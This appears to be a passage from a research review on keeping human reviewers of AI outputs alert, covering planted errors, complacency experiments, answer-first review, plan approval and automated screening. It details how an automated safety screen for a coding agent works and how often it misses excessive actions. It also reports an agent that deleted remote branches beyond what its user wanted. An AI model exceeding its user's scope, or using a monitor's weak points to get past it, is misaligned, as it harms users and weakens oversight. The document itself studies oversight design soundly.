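A catch rate needs to be reported with the number of sound outputs wrongly rejected. Under the signal detection model, if the reviewer rejected 10 of the week's 995 sound outputs, faulty outputs looked about 2.6 standard deviations more suspicious to them than sound ones. If they rejected 300, the difference was only about 0.8, and much of the 60% catch rate came from a general readiness to reject outputs. The airport data don't include the number of wrong rejections.

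Fifty planted errors are also too few for comparing reviewers. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They found that the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicted it well:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is the length of the new test divided by the length of the original. The airport needed about 100 planted items per screener for a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for rough comparisons. With 50 items, k is 0.5 and the reliability falls to about 0.54. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which required between 159 and 324 items. Higher scores meant more items were needed, because it is hard to tell who is better from a test that nearly everyone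 passes.

An average catch rate can also hide a mental set. Suppose that half of the 50 errors were in outputs that looked just like the reviewer's usual work, and that the reviewer caught 11 of those 25 but 19 of the other 25. The total is still 30, but the catch rate is 44% for the familiar-looking outputs and 76% for the others. If the errors were equally hard and the system assigned them at random, that gap would be a reason to suspect that familiarity made the reviewer miss errors.

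### Varied work

A run of similar outputs gives a habit time to form, so designers might break up the run. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on this subject, in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the gauges for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes.

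Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) give more detail in an earlier report on 24 people, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation fixed 14 of them when its reliability was high and 9 when it was low, and people had ten seconds to catch each of the others. The group with varying reliability soon caught more than 80% of these, while detection stayed low in the group with constant reliability. Within the constant group, people with two malfunctions to catch per block did about as well as people with seven, so the rarity of failures does not seem to explain the result, although these subgroups were small.

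The researchers had predicted this from Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that forms when a person first encounters a device and grows stronger each time the device behaves the same way. This resembles a mental set, but a set in how people read the gauges should have persisted when monitoring was the only task. In the 1993 paper, the difference disappeared in that condition, and people detected failures very efficiently. More probably, people with steady automation had shifted their attention to steering and fuel.

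For AI review, this suggests setting aside time for reviewing instead of interrupting other work with approval prompts. Designers should not make an AI system less reliable to keep its reviewers alert. They could instead vary the kind of output, its layout or the frequency of planted errors, but no study has directly tested whether any of these reduces mental set in AI review. In the visual search experiments by Wolfe, Hong and colleagues, mixing tasks did not change how people searched.

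Variation can also do harm. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) argues that behaviour suited to one level of AI reliability can become harmful when that level changes. In its experiment with art, people who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. A reviewer who has just seen a batch of bad output may reject sound work in the next one.

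Airports vary the work by moving people between jobs. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over such a period. A newsletter from the research centre CASRA (2018) describes planted-item data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Rotation should help with fatigue, but a reviewer could still check the same way after a break.

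### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who first record their own answer have to look at the case before the AI's output can direct their attention. This might prevent errors like those in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made the wrong choice more often than people who worked without suggestions. Among those who saw only the AI's label, tutors chose wrongly in 66% of these cases and participants recruited online in about 76%.

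Requiring an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. In its review of earlier work, *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. But three forcing steps failed in an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, especially among participants who enjoyed effortful thinking less. Studies of one-off decisions also cannot show whether a step still works after a reviewer has completed it hundreds of times.

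People who have already formed their own answer can still be swayed by the AI's. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this made them more accurate. They had made their own estimates at least two weeks earlier, and reviewers might be swayed less if their answer were fresh and still visible on the screen. But people in the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues had answered only moments before, and without a warning they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

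The step can also reduce the benefit of good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they used it as a second opinion and 75% without it. The first two scores did not differ reliably, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians had much to gain from following it. When a reviewer's job is instead to catch the AI's rare mistakes, overall scores do not measure how well they do it.

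Independent answers also take time. At two minutes each, 200 would take almost seven hours. Answering first on a random tenth of the outputs would take 40 minutes, but with one fault a day, the sample would include a real fault only about once in ten days. For long outputs, reviewers could instead write down what a sound result should contain, such as which files a code change should modify, but this quicker version is untested.

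### Fewer and larger decisions

When an agent asks permission for 40 commands one at a time, its user can get into the habit of approving them. A user who spends five seconds on each request could instead spend more than three minutes reviewing a single plan. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than permission prompts, though this may only be because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

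Reviewing several steps together can also reveal faults that no single step contains. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, many unsafe actions looked harmless until the volunteer could see the user's instructions and the earlier steps.

But an agent can execute a sound plan badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches from the remote copy as well. The user may have wanted to delete only the local ones. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject a plan worded that way.

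Larger decisions are also harder to check, as Singh and colleagues' results on complex code suggest, and each mistaken approval lets more through. A reasonable compromise is to approve the plan and then stop again before any step that is hard to reverse. Pistillo and colleagues' similar scheme for AI companies is also only a proposal. Companies would publish a list of decisions reserved for people, such as starting large training runs or deploying a model internally. They would also plant flawed proposals among these decisions and report how many the responsible people overrode.

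### Automated screening

An automated screen removes most routine approvals, so reviewers get much less of the repetition that makes approving a habit. In Claude Code's auto mode, rules allow the safest actions, and a language model checks the rest in two stages. The first is a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. The second is slower and uses written reasoning to reconsider whatever the filter flags. The screen receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

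Anthropic tested the screen on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The full screen wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the excessive ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the excessive ones.

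These rates show what would happen if a screen passed its doubtful cases to a person. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are faulty:

| Screen | Sound actions flagged | Faulty actions flagged | Faulty share of flagged actions | Faulty actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 4 | 17 | 81% | 3 |
| Fast filter only | 83 | 19 | 18% | 1 |

With both stages, the person reviews 21 actions instead of 1,000. Most of those 21 deserve rejection, so the reviewer might develop the opposite habit and start rejecting without looking. The fast filter alone misses fewer faults and gives the person a more balanced mix of sound and faulty actions, but it leaves about 100 to review.

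No one reviews the faults that the screen misses. Only about 0.3% of the actions that pass both stages are faulty, compared with 2% before screening, so a person who spot-checks them has even less reason to expect a fault. Auto mode leaves people still fewer cases to review, because Claude tries another approach after a block and returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

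Whether adding a human reviewer to an AI check improves safety depends on how the two are combined. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a person and an AI system that both examine everything, so a fault passes only if both miss it. If the person catches 80% of faults and the AI 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%. When the person sees only flagged cases and may overrule the flag, the catch rates multiply. A screen that catches 83% of faults and a person who confirms 80% of its correct flags would together stop 0.83 × 0.80 = 66%, fewer than the screen alone.

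The assumption of unrelated mistakes is roughly right for Anthropic's paid testers and auto mode. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 100 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have got past both, and 110 did. Different AI systems can also catch some of the errors that others miss. The best single system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93, though Litvak did not count false alarms.

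Over time, automated screening can make human reviewers worse at finding problems themselves. After clinics introduced AI-assisted detection in colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. Gan and Gan cite this as the closest real-world observation of the problem, but the colonoscopy study was observational, so changes in patients or effort might also explain the fall.

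Gan and Gan's model shows how such a decline could follow from sensible decisions. A better checker makes human skill less valuable while it works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their simulation, the best checker raised detection to 99.3%, compared with 86.8% for the weakest. But when the checker first failed, staff who had relied on the best one detected 21.5% of errors, while those who had relied on the weakest detected 75.0%. The exact figures depend on invented parameters.

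As a remedy, they suggest copying the rules for nuclear reactor operators. Reviewers would have to do a minimum amount of checking without the tool and take regular tests without it, and anyone who fell below the minimum would practise under supervision. No one has tested these rules with reviewers of AI work. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

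### Questions that require a finding

A reviewer can give the same answer to every yes-or-no prompt. A question such as "Which account number does the original invoice show?" has a different answer for each output, so the reviewer cannot answer it by reflex. The question must require the reviewer to consult the source document, because a reviewer who can copy the answer from the AI's summary can respond without checking anything.

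The wording of the question seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested different review steps for people checking an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. People missed errors least often with a step about the plan's assumptions and most often with one built around what-if questions. The difference was statistically clear but fairly small, and no other pair of groups differed reliably. This may be because reviewers can check an assumption against the task, while a hypothetical question can lead them away from it.

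More explanation from the AI does not replace a good question. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning made people rely more on wrong suggestions, and highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A good question should therefore come with a direct link to the passage or record needed to answer it.

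Adding one such question to each of 200 outputs a day takes 50 minutes if each answer takes 15 seconds. Repeating the same question can also create a new mental set. Reviewers who always look up the account number may stop looking at the amount, so the question should change from output to output and sometimes be about what is missing.

Participants in Beck and colleagues' study missed more faults when only rejections took extra work. Requiring a finding for approvals as well would remove that incentive to approve, but no experiment has yet tested this over a long run of AI outputs.
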